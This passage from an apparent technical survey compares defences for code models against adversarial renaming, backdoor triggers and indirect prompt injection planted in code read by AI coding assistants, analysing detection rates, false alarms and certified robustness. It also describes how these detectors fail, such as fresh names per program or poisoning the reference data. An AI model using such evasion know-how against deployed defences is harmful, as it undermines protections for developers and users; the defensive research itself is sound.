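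These results don't show that a 4-gram model could replace a slower detector for adversarial inputs, because KillBadCode relies on the same trigger appearing in many programs. In one example from the KillBadCode paper, deleting the harmless token `hex` had a larger effect than deleting the trigger `rb`, which stood out only in the totals for the whole dataset. An attacker who picks new names for each program leaves no repeated token, and a reactive defence has to judge each program as it arrives.

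The method also depends on details unrelated to speed, such as the choice of tokenizer. Using CodeBERT's tokenizer instead of CodeLlama's lowered the average detection rate on the defect detection task from 100% to 8.37%.

Speed also matters less in this setting. Engineers clean a training set once, before training begins, so even the 21 hours CodeLlama takes might be acceptable if it worked well. A detector in front of a deployed model delays every request, and a programmer waiting for an answer would notice a delay of 3.5 seconds per function.

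### Screening in two stages

A system can save computation by running a fast test on every program and a slow test only on the programs that the fast one marks as suspicious. If the fast test costs c₁, the slow test costs c₂ and a share q of programs goes on to the slow test, the expected cost per program is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

The system raises an alarm only if both tests flag the program, so its overall detection rate is

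$$D = d_1 \times d_2 \le d_1$$

Here d₁ is the share of adversarial inputs that the fast test flags, and d₂ is the share of those that the slow test also flags. The slow test can't catch an attack that the fast test missed, so the whole system's detection rate can't exceed d₁. The false positive rates multiply in the same way.

CodeGarrison can serve as an example of a fast test. On ALERT, it detected 96.8% of adversarial programs and flagged about 6.5% of clean ones. Suppose it takes one pass and a leave-one-out check takes 7.55. Since nearly all incoming programs are clean, q is close to 6.5%, and the average is about 1.5 passes per program, a fifth of what running the leave-one-out check on everything would take. Together, the two tests can catch at most 96.8% of the attacks.

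An unfamiliar attack can reduce both detection and the computation saved by screening. When CodeGarrison's training left out CodeFooler, it detected 77.0% of CodeFooler's programs and flagged about 55% of clean ones. At those rates, the average number of passes would rise to 5.2 and the ceiling on detection would fall to 77%. Lowering the fast test's threshold would raise the ceiling again, but it would also send more clean code to the slower test. Given the number of passes each test takes, screening saves nothing once q exceeds 87%.

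An attack can also increase the amount of computing needed, because a search like ALERT's could send far more inputs to the slow test than normal traffic does. A system with only enough computing power for normal traffic would then slow down for everyone.

In *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extended KillBadCode and found that a second stage can reduce false alarms with little downside. Their version, DetBadCode, adds two checks on the tokens that KillBadCode flags as suspicious. The first drops tokens that occur about equally often with every label, since a trigger should occur mostly with the label the attacker chose. The second keeps a program if the suspicious token is an essential part of it. For example, removing `rb` from `get_credential_rb` doesn't change the name's meaning, so `rb` is treated as nonessential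 and probably planted.

On three attacks against defect detection, these checks cut the average false positive rate from about 14% to 6.25%. Running time rose from 20 to 25 minutes, and the detection rate stayed at 100%.

That detection rate depends on which triggers are used and on whether the reference code is clean. DetBadCode detected 94.22% of triggers that a language model wrote to fit the surrounding code, and it wrongly flagged 23.52% of clean programs. When Yuan and colleagues put triggers into 0.5% of the supposedly clean programs that train the 4-gram model, KillBadCode's detection rate on code-repair data fell from 100% to 0.11%. The check on labels is also difficult to use in a reactive defence, because it needs a large set of labelled programs, not just the incoming one.

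### CodeSentinel's three layers

CodeSentinel screens parts of a program rather than the whole. Cheng and colleagues built it to detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in code that a programmer's AI assistant will later read. Some of these attacks insert hidden instructions or strange strings, unlike the adversarial inputs discussed so far. Others only rename identifiers or rewrite code without changing its behaviour.

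CodeSentinel parses the code and collects four kinds of suspicious parts: comments, text strings, identifiers and possible decoys, which are blocks that may draw a model's attention but have little connection to the rest of the program. These parts then go through three layers:

1. Fixed rules search for known phrases that try to override instructions, invisible characters and unusual punctuation. A decoy's score is its prominence multiplied by one minus its connection to the main program, both on a scale from 0 to 1. This layer doesn't run a language model.
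2. A local language model, called the surrogate, measures how hard each token is to predict. CodeSentinel averages the hardest tokens within each part, so a long file can't hide a short planted string. It compares the result with normal values for parts of the same kind, because comments and identifiers aren't equally predictable.
3. CodeSentinel replaces one part at a time with something neutral and measures how much the surrogate's output changes. A renamed identifier gets another new name, and a string becomes a harmless string of the same type.

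The third layer is a form of leave-one-out detection. Its score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the surrogate's output probabilities before and after the replacement, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Because CodeSentinel uses the surrogate's probabilities and not the victim model's, it can protect commercial models that don't return confidence scores. But it could miss a name that misleads the victim model without affecting the surrogate.

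### How surprise limits the expensive layer

Testing every part in the third layer would take too long, so CodeSentinel first computes a surprise score for each one:

$$\mathrm{Surp}(n)=\operatorname{TopMean}_i\,\big|\,r_i^{\text{context}}-r_i^{\text{alone}}\,\big|$$

Here r is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to token *i* of part *n*, computed first with the surrounding code and then without it. TopMean is the average of the largest differences between the two values. Only parts above a threshold go on to the third layer, up to a fixed number.

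The score is meant to find names that depend strongly on their context, not just rare names. But the formula ignores whether context makes a name more or less likely, so it may also select many ordinary names. In an invented example, the surrogate gives `buf` a probability of 1 in 1,000 on its own and 1 in 2 when the name has already appeared in the function, a difference of 6.2. A planted name that falls from 1 in 1,000 on its own to 1 in 100,000 in context scores only 4.6. Ordinary names could then take up the limited places, and an attacker can make this more likely by adding surprising but harmless parts.

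Cheng and colleagues also save time by not testing a part again once a layer has flagged it. This helps little with clean code, because the first two layers should flag almost nothing in it. Since most incoming code is clean, most of the time saved must come from the surprise score and the limit.

Selection makes more sense for the long files that coding assistants read, which may contain hundreds of names and comments, than for short programs. The smallest surrogates have 350 million parameters, 2.8 times as many as CodeBERT, so with a limit of five parts, one full run and five replacement runs would take about as much computation as 17 CodeBERT passes. Masking all the identifiers in an average program from Han and colleagues would take about half as much.

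### What CodeSentinel detected

Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel against CodeGarrison, KillBadCode and DePA, which looks for lines of code that are unusually hard to predict. The scores below are F1 for individual parts of the code:

| Attack | Main method | CodeSentinel | CodeGarrison | DePA | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEC | Inserted strings | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
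| ShadowCode | Inserted strings | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| XOXO | Rewriting that keeps behaviour | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| ITGen | Renaming | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Flashboom | Decoy code | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| CoTDeceptor | Disguised code | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

KillBadCode's low scores suggest that its success on training data doesn't carry over to single inputs, although the attacks also differed. CodeGarrison did better than CodeSentinel on Flashboom and nearly as well on CoTDeceptor, so CodeSentinel's extra layers don't help equally against every attack.

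Of the six attacks, XOXO and ITGen are the most similar to the adversarial inputs in the rest of the research. They were also the hardest for CodeSentinel to handle when unfamiliar. When Cheng and colleagues chose the thresholds without examples of the attack being tested, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.67 for XOXO and from 0.77 to 0.63 for ITGen, but didn't fall for the other four.

Cheng and colleagues also measured each layer separately. The third layer was the best detector on its own, but also the slowest. Adding layers raised the detection rate while precision stayed about the same, so a version without the third layer would be faster but would miss more attacks. KillBadCode's result was the opposite, probably because its larger models measured the same property as its smaller ones, predictability, but less sharply, whereas Cheng's third layer measures influence, which the other layers don't.

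An F1 score doesn't determine the detection rate. A score of 0.80 could mean that CodeSentinel finds 80% of planted parts and 80% of its flags are correct, or that it finds 67% and all its flags are correct. Its AUC is 0.82, again for individual parts. Cheng and colleagues report false positive rates only in charts, and a rate for individual parts would understate how often the tool wrongly flags whole programs. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of parts, independently of one another, it would raise at least one false alarm in 18% of clean programs with 20 parts.

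The tests on clean code suggest that false alarms are common. After CodeSentinel cleaned harmless samples from RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, the share of exact matches fell from 100% to 67.33%. The starting value of 100% suggests that the test compares results with and without the cleaning. If so, CodeSentinel must have changed at least 32% of these samples. Many changes were probably small, since a measure of partial overlap fell by only about 6 points.

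Removing the flagged parts lowered the attack success rate on other models, from 27.11% to 7.72% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18.32% to 5.81% for GPT-5.1-Codex-mini and from 24.14% to 8.28% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### How many alarms are real

As the earlier example with 100,000 programs showed, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If a share π of programs is adversarial, and a detector has detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of its alarms that are real is

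$$P(\text{adversarial}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Consider a detector with a 92% detection rate and a 6% false positive rate, similar to the trained detectors described earlier. If one program in 1,000 is adversarial, only about 1.5% of the detector's alarms are real, and a reviewer has to go through about 65 false alarms for each attack found.

Changing one rate at a time shows which of them matters:

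| Detection rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 92% | 1% | 8.4% |
| 85% | 0.6% | 12.4% |
| 92% | 0.092% | 50% |

A tenfold cut in false alarms would help the reviewer a great deal, even if the detector missed a few more attacks, whereas perfect detection would hardly help. A faster detector with a detection rate 7 points lower may therefore be the better choice if it raises far fewer false alarms. A faster detector that keeps its detection rate by flagging more clean code would be worse.

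Two-stage screening can reduce false positives by flagging a program only when both stages flag it. If each stage had a 92% detection rate and a 6% false positive rate, and their errors were independent, the system would catch 85% of attacks and flag 0.36% of clean programs. About 19% of its alarms would be real. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both stages are likely to flag an unusual but harmless program.

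It makes sense to set the threshold by the number of false alarms that reviewers can handle. A team that receives 10,000 programs a day and can check 20 alarms needs a false positive rate of at most 0.2%. The team should then compare two detectors at that rate rather than by AUC, which also counts performance at false positive rates too high for it to handle.

For example, suppose one detector catches 60% of attacks with no false alarms, and its detection rate rises linearly to 100% as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 100%. A second detector's detection rate rises linearly from 0 to 100% as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 40%, and stays at 100% after that. Both have an AUC of 0.8, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches 60.4% of attacks and the second catches 2.5%. CodeSentinel's AUC of 0.82 could come from either kind of curve.

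*NeuroTrace* (2026) detects adversarial inputs from records of a model's internal computations. Alongside AUC, it reports two more useful figures, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate and the false positive rate at a 95% detection rate. Even a 1% false positive rate is too high for a busy repository, but measuring lower rates requires a lot of clean code. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test on 1,000 clean programs would produce one false alarm on average, and more than a third of such tests would produce none.

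## What can be done with a suspect input?

When attacks are rare, most of the programs a detector flags are clean. Engineers therefore have to choose a response that handles clean code well, even if another would stop slightly more attacks.

### After the alarm

The simplest response is to refuse to answer. This stops the attack, but a developer whose clean program is flagged gets no answer and has nothing in the code to correct. A system can instead send the program to a human reviewer, who should answer the original question, such as whether the function contains a flaw, as well as check for tampering. Clean programs are then only delayed, but the reviews can take a lot of work. If a team receives 10,000 clean programs a day, flags 5% of them and spends five minutes on each, the reviews take about 42 hours of work a day.

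Masking the suspect name is the automatic repair that needs the least extra computation. A leave-one-out detector has already run the victim model on the masked copy, so the system can use that answer. For the invented function with the planted name `mp3`, the model assigns a probability of 0.75 to the correct answer, "defective", when it reads the masked copy.

The same repair can make the model's answer wrong when the program is clean. OSEQL, for example, flags a program only if removing one line reverses the model's answer. If there are two possible answers and the first one was right, the answer after the repair is wrong. CodePurify, by Mu and colleagues, repairs a single part of the program, which may not be enough if an attack has changed several names.

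The remaining choices are to rewrite the program or to take a vote over altered copies of it. Some published methods do this only for flagged programs. Others, including CoDefense and ENBECOME (the voting defence by Han and colleagues), process every program and need no detector:

| Method | Programs it changes | Extra work per program | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP-Shield | Flagged ones | A model with 7 billion parameters writes the program out again | The victim model's answers |
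| CodeImprove | Flagged ones | A search lasting 50 to 59 seconds | The victim model's layers |
| CoDefense | All | One normalisation | Retraining of the victim model |
| ENBECOME | All | 100 runs of the victim model | The victim model's answers |

Whichever method a team uses, only the victim model should receive the rewritten code. A new function name could break other files that call the function, and the programmer did not ask for the change.

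### Renaming with a language model

EP-Shield, which rates how natural a program's names are, also has a repair step. To train it, Mu and colleagues gave GPT-4 successful adversarial programs and told it to find the names an attacker had probably replaced, choose names the original program might have used, and change nothing else. They ran the victim model on each result and kept only the repairs that restored the right answer. This left more than 46,000 pairs of altered and repaired programs, and they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on half of them.

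In the earlier example, an attack renamed the Java function `float4` to `f256`, and the victim model's summary became "Calculate the F256 value of two bits". EP-Shield renamed the function `calculateFloat` and its parameters `byte1` to `byte4`, and also expanded `mant` to `mantissa`, which the attacker hadn't touched. The new summary was "Calculate a float from four bytes", with a BLEU score of 27.16, slightly above the 25.28 for the original code. EP-Shield thus writes a version with more descriptive names instead of reconstructing the original program, and those names may help the victim model even on code that wasn't attacked.

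The paper is unclear about whether the student sees the original program. The training formula lists it among the inputs, but the published instructions contain only the altered program. If the student had seen the originals during the test, it could have copied their names, and the success rates would be too high. The new names in the example suggest that it didn't see them.

A language model seems able to do much of the repair without special training. Before Mu and colleagues trained Qwen for repair, it restored CodeBERT's correct answer in clone detection for 64% to 81% of adversarial programs, depending on the attack. After training, it did so for 98% to 99%. Many attacks stop as soon as the answer changes, so any of many sensible renamings may undo them.

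Mu and colleagues don't report how the victim model's answers change when EP-Shield renames clean code. Descriptive names should do less damage than masks. But the repair model was trained only on attacked programs, with instructions to look for replaced names, so it wasn't trained to leave clean code unchanged. At the suggested threshold, 3.9% to 9.5% of clean programs would go through renaming. If that made one in ten of the correct answers on those programs wrong, overall accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point.

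### Searching for a version the model can handle

CodeImprove flags programs on which the victim model's layers disagree, and then looks for an equivalent program on which they agree. Rathnasuriya and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over several generations:

1. Apply each of 15 kinds of edit to the flagged program, such as renaming, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or inserting code that never runs. Each edit produces one candidate.
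2. Compute the validity score of every candidate, and keep the better half.
3. Apply a sequence of further edits to these candidates, plus a random one to keep them varied.
4. Score the results and continue from the best one, for at most three generations, until its score exceeds the detection threshold.
5. Give the winner to the victim model. If no candidate exceeds the threshold, use the original program.

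In one example, CodeBERT had wrongly classified a competition program as free of defects, with a validity score of 0.0221. The search split some declarations, changed the order of statements and rewrote a comparison and an increment. The score rose to 0.7377, and CodeBERT gave the right label, "wrong output".

The search works better than random editing. On Devign, it corrected 39.9% of the wrong answers that CodeImprove had flagged for CodeBERT, compared with 11.1% for random edits and 6.8% for a simpler search that made one improvement at a time.

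However, CodeImprove turned 2.6% of CodeBERT's right answers on Devign into wrong ones. (The paper also gives this figure as 4.5%, but only 2.6% fits the published accuracy.) CodeImprove had mistakenly flagged just 13.7% of the right answers, so about 19% of those it flagged became wrong. On the CodeChef programs, the same calculation gives 32% to 42%, depending on the model.

CodeImprove still raised CodeBERT's accuracy because CodeBERT had so many wrong answers to correct. Among Devign's 2,732 test programs, the rates imply that CodeImprove corrected about 286 wrong answers and made about 45 correct ones wrong. At the same rates, it would lower the accuracy of a model that was right 98% of the time by about 2 percentage points. CodeImprove keeps the original program when its search fails, but this only partly protects against such losses.

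One of the 15 edits may also change what a program does, because it deletes statements that print debugging hints, such as `printf()`. CodeChef judges a program by its output, so deleting the wrong `printf()` could change the correct label.

It is unclear how well the search would repair adversarial inputs, because Rathnasuriya and colleagues tested it on ordinary programs that the models got wrong. The search favours versions of a program for which the model's layers give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. If an attack has led all the layers to the same wrong answer, CodeImprove won't flag the program, and if it has misled most of them, the search may find a version for which the rest give the wrong answer too. In *A Framework for On the Fly Input Refinement for Deep Learning Models*, Rathnasuriya (2025) proposes extending the approach to text, by replacing words with synonyms,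 and to images, by adjusting brightness or contrast.

*Advancing Language Models for Code-related Tasks* (Tian, 2026) lists CodeDenoise, an earlier method from 2023, as a "code denoising technique", where the noise is names that mislead the model. Rathnasuriya and colleagues write that CodeDenoise changes only identifiers and uses the victim model's predictions to guide the correction. They report that it fixed 20.45% of inputs in defect prediction with CodeBERT, while CodeImprove fixed 32.8%.

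That comparison probably makes CodeImprove look better than it is. The two teams used different test programs, and the 32.8% is a share of only the wrong answers that CodeImprove had flagged. As a share of all wrong answers, it is about 19%. If the figure for CodeDenoise refers to all wrong answers, the two methods did about equally well, although CodeImprove can also handle problems in a program's structure.

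### Normalising every program

A normaliser rewrites every program into a standard form before the model reads it. It might, for instance, rename the variables `v1`, `v2` and so on in order of appearance, delete code that can never run, and turn every `for` loop into a `while` loop. Write N(x) for the standard form of program x. If an attacker's version x′ has the same standard form, the model receives identical input and has to give the same answer:

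$$N(x)=N(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(N(x))=f(N(x'))$$

This protection is exact for edits that the normaliser undoes completely, however the attacker found them. But no normaliser can undo every semantics-preserving change, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same. An attacker can look for edits that the normaliser's rules don't cover.

*CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) normalises code at several levels of detail, so it can deal with attacks on both names and structure. It normalises the training programs, retrains the victim model on them, and then normalises each new program before the model reads it. Without the retraining, the model would receive code in an unfamiliar style. CoDefense is therefore part proactive and part reactive, and a customer who can't retrain a commercial model can't use it in this form.

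CoDefense stopped 95.33% of attacks on average in tests on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. The attacks were WIR-Random and ALERT, which change names, and StyleTransfer, which inserts dead code and restructures the program. Where CoDefense failed, the edits may have survived normalisation, or the retrained model may have been wrong about the program anyway.

Tian and colleagues left out attacks that insert calls to faulty or invented library functions. These attacks change what the program does, and the researchers assume that other checks would catch them. Relying on other checks is reasonable if a project runs tests and vulnerability scanners, but normalisation gives no protection against these attacks if those checks fail.

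CoDefense has no detector, so it raises no false alarms, but it changes all the clean code. If a normaliser removes every meaningful name, the model loses evidence that is useful on clean programs. Retraining lets the model learn to use other evidence, which may not fully replace what it lost. A repair tool that changes 5% of clean programs can damage each one more than a normaliser that changes them all, and still reduce overall accuracy less.

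### Voting over 100 altered copies

ENBECOME relies on the fragility of adversarial names. Han and colleagues found that when they made small random changes to the names in an adversarial program, the victim model usually gave the right answer again. Their defence works as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the incoming program.
2. In each copy, select 90% of the identifiers at random.
3. Insert, replace or delete random characters in the selected names, with more edits for longer names. For example, `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. Every occurrence of a name changes in the same way.
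4. Run the victim model on all the copies and return the most common answer.

This needs only the model's answers, so it would work with a commercial model that returns no confidence scores. Using more than 100 copies doesn't seem to help. In a test on 1,000 programs, ALERT misled the undefended model 47.0% of the time. Its success rate was 8.8% with 100 copies and 8.9% with either 1,000 or 10,000. Raising the share of characters to edit from 30% to 100% lowered the success rate only slightly, from 10.2% to 9.1%.

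The vote can also change a right answer on a clean program. CodeBERT's accuracy in defect detection was 61.86% without voting and 62.15% with it. (The paper's abstract reports this 0.29-point difference as a drop, but the detailed results show a rise.) The larger CodeLlama's accuracy fell from 48.16% to 45.75%, and accuracy on CodeChef fell by 4.26 points. These are net changes, so the vote may have altered many more individual answers.

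A team could save most of the computation by voting only on flagged programs. If a detector sent 5% of programs to a vote, the average program would need about 6 forward passes, plus the computation for detection. Any attack that the detector missed would also skip the vote, but a false alarm would do less harm than if the system refused to answer flagged programs.

### A certificate for seven identifiers

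ENBECOME also calculates a certified radius, the number of names that an attacker could supposedly rename without changing the vote. Suppose a program has *h* identifiers, each copy leaves *k* of them untouched and hides the rest, and the attacker has renamed *r*. If all the renamed identifiers are among the hidden ones, copies of the original and of the attacked program should look the same. The probability that at least one renamed identifier is left untouched is

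$$\beta = 1-\frac{\binom{h-r}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose the *k* untouched identifiers, and the numerator is the number of those ways that avoid the renamed ones.

The software then estimates what share of all possible copies would get the right answer. From the 100 votes it calculates a cautious lower estimate, p_L, and an upper estimate, p_U. It certifies *r* renamings if

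$$p_L-\beta\,p_U>0.5$$

In other words, the right answer should keep its majority even after losing the votes that the attacker could influence.

Take a program with seven identifiers, close to the average of 6.55 in the defect-detection data. Selecting 90% of them means editing six and leaving one untouched, so *k* = 1 and β is simply r/7. If all 100 votes are correct, the estimates are 0.933 and almost exactly 1. If 80 are correct, they are about 0.65 and 0.90. The last two columns show the left side of the inequality:

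| Names renamed (r) | β | 100 correct votes | 80 correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.790 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.648 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.505 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.362 | 0.14 |

A unanimous vote certifies three renamed identifiers, and 80 correct votes certify one.

Han and colleagues first define *k* as the number of identifiers they edit, but their proof uses it for the number left unedited. With *k* = 6, β would be 0.857 for a single renaming, and even a unanimous vote would score only 0.076. The calculation can give useful results only with the second meaning.

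The average radius was 1.63 for defect detection and 2.39 for clone detection, where programs have 8.20 identifiers on average. In a separate defect-detection comparison of five models, it ranged from 1.02 for CodeLlama to 1.85 for CodeBERT. Some programs have a radius of 0, so they aren't protected against even one renaming. The paper is inconsistent about whether the vote withstands *r* renamings or only fewer than *r*. If the second version is right, the published radii above 0 are one too high.

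The algorithm also needs the correct label, which is unknown in use, and it gives no radius when the vote is wrong. A valid certificate could still show that the original program would have received the same answer if the attacker had renamed no more than *r* identifiers, but not that this answer was correct.

### Two weak steps in the proof

The proof assumes that every identifier outside the untouched group is completely hidden, but ENBECOME only misspells these identifiers. If an attacker renames the parameter `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, a copy of the attacked program may contain `CPUArQhState`, which keeps most of the attacker's name. A copy of the original program would contain a misspelling of `inverse`, so the model may classify the two copies differently.

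In the example with seven identifiers and one renaming, six out of seven copies contain the attacker's name in misspelt form. The proof assumes the attacker can't change the votes from any of these copies. If the attacker can, the formula doesn't limit how many, so the certified radius is not a guarantee.

The argument does work for a defence that really hides the input, such as randomly masking words in English text, which Han and colleagues cite from earlier work. A mask symbol removes the word entirely, so if all the altered words are masked, the copies of the original and altered sentences are identical.

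The second weak step would remain even with perfect masking. The attacker can remove votes only from copies that the model answered correctly and in which a renamed identifier was left untouched. Han and colleagues bound the probability of both by multiplying the two separate probabilities. That is correct if the events are independent, but whether the model answers correctly may depend on the names the attacker changes.

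Suppose the model classifies a seven-identifier program correctly when the one visible name is any of five helpful ones, and wrongly when it is either of the other two. The right answer then gets 5/7 of the votes, or 71%. For two renamings, β is 2/7, and the formula gives

$$\frac{5}{7}-\frac{2}{7}\cdot\frac{5}{7}=\frac{25}{49}\approx 0.51$$

Two renamings can change the majority even though this value is above 0.5, which should make them harmless. If an attacker replaces two of the five helpful names with misleading ones, the right answer can fall to 3/7 of the votes, or 43%.

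This example assumes that the vote shares are known exactly. With 100 copies, the cautious lower estimate makes such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. For seven identifiers and one renaming, 78 correct votes give about 0.505 under the published formula, just enough for a certificate. A valid masking proof can subtract β alone, because the probability of two events together is never greater than that of either one. That gives about 0.488, which isn't enough. A proof can also multiply β by the share of right answers among only the copies that leave a renamed identifier untouched, but this share may be higher than the overall one.

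Neither problem affects the experimental results, in which ENBECOME made the attacks much less successful. ENBECOME may also withstand as many renamings as the certificate states, even though the proof doesn't establish this. One test would be to search thoroughly for successful attacks that rename at most two identifiers in programs with a certified radius of 2. A single success, confirmed with enough copies to rule out chance, would refute the certificate for that program.

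Engineers could repair both steps by replacing each hidden identifier with a neutral placeholder, which keeps the syntax valid, and subtracting only β. A unanimous vote would still certify three renamings out of seven. But each copy would contain only one real name, and the victim model might classify it less accurately than a copy with misspelt names, which keep some of their meaning.

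## Which protects better in direct comparison?

Few published experiments compare a reactive defence with a form of adversarial training on the same task, and most of those test repair or voting rather than detection alone. The reactive defence usually protects better, but the margin depends on the kind of adversarial training it is compared with, and several of the experiments included no new attacks on the defended models.

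### Outlier detection and retraining

An early comparison, *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2020), comes closest to testing a detector. Yefet, Alon and Yahav compared their outlier rule, which hides the variable name that fits least well with the others, with several ways of retraining code2vec. For adversarial training, they trained the model on each program together with a version altered by one step of their attack, which made training about three times slower. For adversarial fine-tuning, they trained the model normally, then trained it for one pass on altered programs only. They also tried hiding every variable name, with and without retraining.

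| Defence | Retraining | F1 on clean code | Renaming attacks that failed | Dead-code attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 6.00% | 22–23% |
| Outlier detection | No | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.73% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 94.98 | 68.80% | 99.33% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Yes | 85.12 | 13.59% | 31.07% |
| Hiding all names | No | 79.98 | 100% | 100% |
| Hiding all names | Yes | 90.40 | 100% | 100% |

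Outlier detection did slightly better than adversarial training against renaming and slightly worse against dead code. It also seems to lose fewer points on clean code, but that comparison is biased against retraining because the test contained only methods that the undefended model had named correctly, so a retrained model could only lose points. Two models that Yefet and colleagues retrained with no defence, only a smaller vocabulary, scored 98.00 and 98.99. One or two of the five points that adversarial training lost may therefore come from retraining itself.

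The retrained model was also an easier target. The attack uses the gradients of the model it targets, so it could presumably adjust to the new weights, but the attacker didn't know that an outlier detector was screening inputs to the original model. Under those conditions, a lead of 74% to 69% is too small to show which defense protects better.

Yefet and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as the method name `load`. Against renaming, outlier detection did better on six of the ten target names and adversarial training on four. On average, 90.3% of the attacks failed against outlier detection and 92.8% against adversarial training. Outlier detection was less reliable, though, because with `load` as the target only 60.27% of attacks failed, barely more than the 55.65% that failed with no defence. The lowest figure for adversarial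 training was 78.17%.

The two rows for hiding all names show how retraining can improve a reactive defence. Hiding the names makes renaming attacks useless, but it lowered code2vec's F1 by 20 points when the model was trained on code with names. Training it on code without names halved that drop.

### Repair against adversarial fine-tuning

Mu and colleagues compared EP-Shield's repair step, which gives suspect code more natural names, with adversarial fine-tuning. The figures below are the share of adversarial programs on which the victim model gave the right answer again, over four renaming attacks:

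| Task | Victim model | Adversarial fine-tuning | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 89.32% | 98.81% |
| Clone detection | CodeGPT | 20.82% | 98.22% |
| Clone detection | PLBART | 89.77% | 98.64% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 92.22% | 95.93% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeGPT | 88.45% | 93.39% |
| Vulnerability detection | PLBART | 87.51% | 87.24% |
| Code summarisation | CodeBERT | 74.74% | 91.08% |
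| Code summarisation | CodeGPT | 65.86% | 89.00% |
| Code summarisation | PLBART | 80.22% | 89.70% |

EP-Shield leads in eight of the nine rows, and the result for PLBART on vulnerability detection is nearly a tie. The gap is widest in summarisation, apart from CodeGPT's result on clone detection.

The 20.82% for CodeGPT looks more like a failed training run than a property of adversarial fine-tuning. Clone detection is a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would get about half of these programs right. All of them had misled the original CodeGPT, so a model that fine-tuning had barely changed would score close to zero. Mu and colleagues take the result as evidence that adversarial fine-tuning is unstable. The improvement of up to 83.36% reported in their abstract comes from this case, though the detailed results give 83.63 percentage points. EP-Shield's average lead is 17 points with this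 case included and about 9.5 without it.

EP-Shield may have beaten the weaker version of adversarial training. Mu and colleagues cite Yefet and colleagues for their fine-tuning baseline, and fine-tuning was far weaker than full adversarial training on code2vec.

EP-Shield also had a lot of training, in which it learned to repair programs from the same four attacks used in the main test. Before that training, the underlying Qwen model protected less well than adversarial fine-tuning against all four attacks in clone detection with CodeBERT. The comparison is thus between two ways of learning from known attacks, one that changes the victim model and one that trains a separate model to clean up the victim's input.

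This makes the results for RNNS, an attack that EP-Shield had not trained on, more informative. In vulnerability detection, the two defences restored these shares of right answers:

| Victim model | Adversarial fine-tuning | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 73.02% | 99.50% |
| CodeGPT | 66.00% | 97.34% |
| PLBART | 82.35% | 87.32% |

Adversarial fine-tuning did worse against RNNS than against the four familiar attacks, by 19 points for CodeBERT and 22 for CodeGPT. EP-Shield did at least as well against RNNS as against those four. Its method of replacing odd names with sensible ones doesn't depend on how the attacker chose them, which is probably the best argument for repair. But RNNS only changes names, and EP-Shield can't undo an edit to a program's structure.

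EP-Shield performed less well on a different task, authorship attribution. In Mu and colleagues' tests with CodeBERT, it restored 69% to 77% of correct answers, while adversarial fine-tuning restored 58% to 65%.

### How the test programs affect EP-Shield's lead

Mu and colleagues may have tested EP-Shield on programs that were easier to repair than usual. They describe the test programs as the unused half of their repair data, from which they had already removed every program that GPT-4 failed to repair. GPT-4 should therefore score close to 100% on them. Its published scores for CodeBERT are only 92% to 98%, so those scores may come from the unfiltered programs. The filter kept roughly 92% of the programs (more than 46,000 of more than 50,000), which would be consistent with that explanation.

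A filtered test would not reverse the ranking for CodeBERT, even if EP-Shield had failed on every program the filter removed and the fine-tuned model had got them all right. If we take GPT-4's scores as the share of programs that survived the filter, EP-Shield would still lead by 95.6% to 89.7% in clone detection, 94.2% to 92.4% in vulnerability detection and 83.8% to 76.8% in summarisation.

The percentages also don't account for how often the attacks succeed without a defence. In vulnerability detection, ALERT misled the undefended CodeBERT on 1.67% of programs. Fine-tuning would reduce that to about 0.13% and repair to about 0.05%, if neither defence spoils answers that the attack had left alone. That is too small a difference to decide between them. In summarisation, MHM succeeded 90.55% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 24% after fine-tuning and 6% after repair, which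 is a large enough difference to affect the choice.

### Adding the detection step

In this experiment, EP-Shield repaired programs that Mu and colleagues already knew to be adversarial. A deployed system has to detect them first, a step that adversarial fine-tuning doesn't need. Any adversarial program the detector misses still misleads the victim model. If the detector flags a share *d* of adversarial programs and repair works on a share *p* of those, the system restores the right answer for only *d* × *p* of adversarial programs.

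For CodeBERT, EP-Shield would need a detection rate of at least 82% in summarisation, 90% in clone detection and 96% in vulnerability detection just to draw level with fine-tuning. It has no published detection rate, so the last column below substitutes the share of adversarial programs that GPT-4 scored 1 or 2 with the originals for comparison, which is probably optimistic. The column multiplies this share by EP-Shield's repair rate:

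| Attack on CodeBERT | Task | Adversarial fine-tuning | Repair alone | Detection, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | Clone detection | 89.71% | 98.89% | 91.0% |
| ALERT | Vulnerability detection | 92.40% | 97.27% | 93.3% |
| ALERT | Code summarisation | 80.78% | 91.28% | 69.5% |
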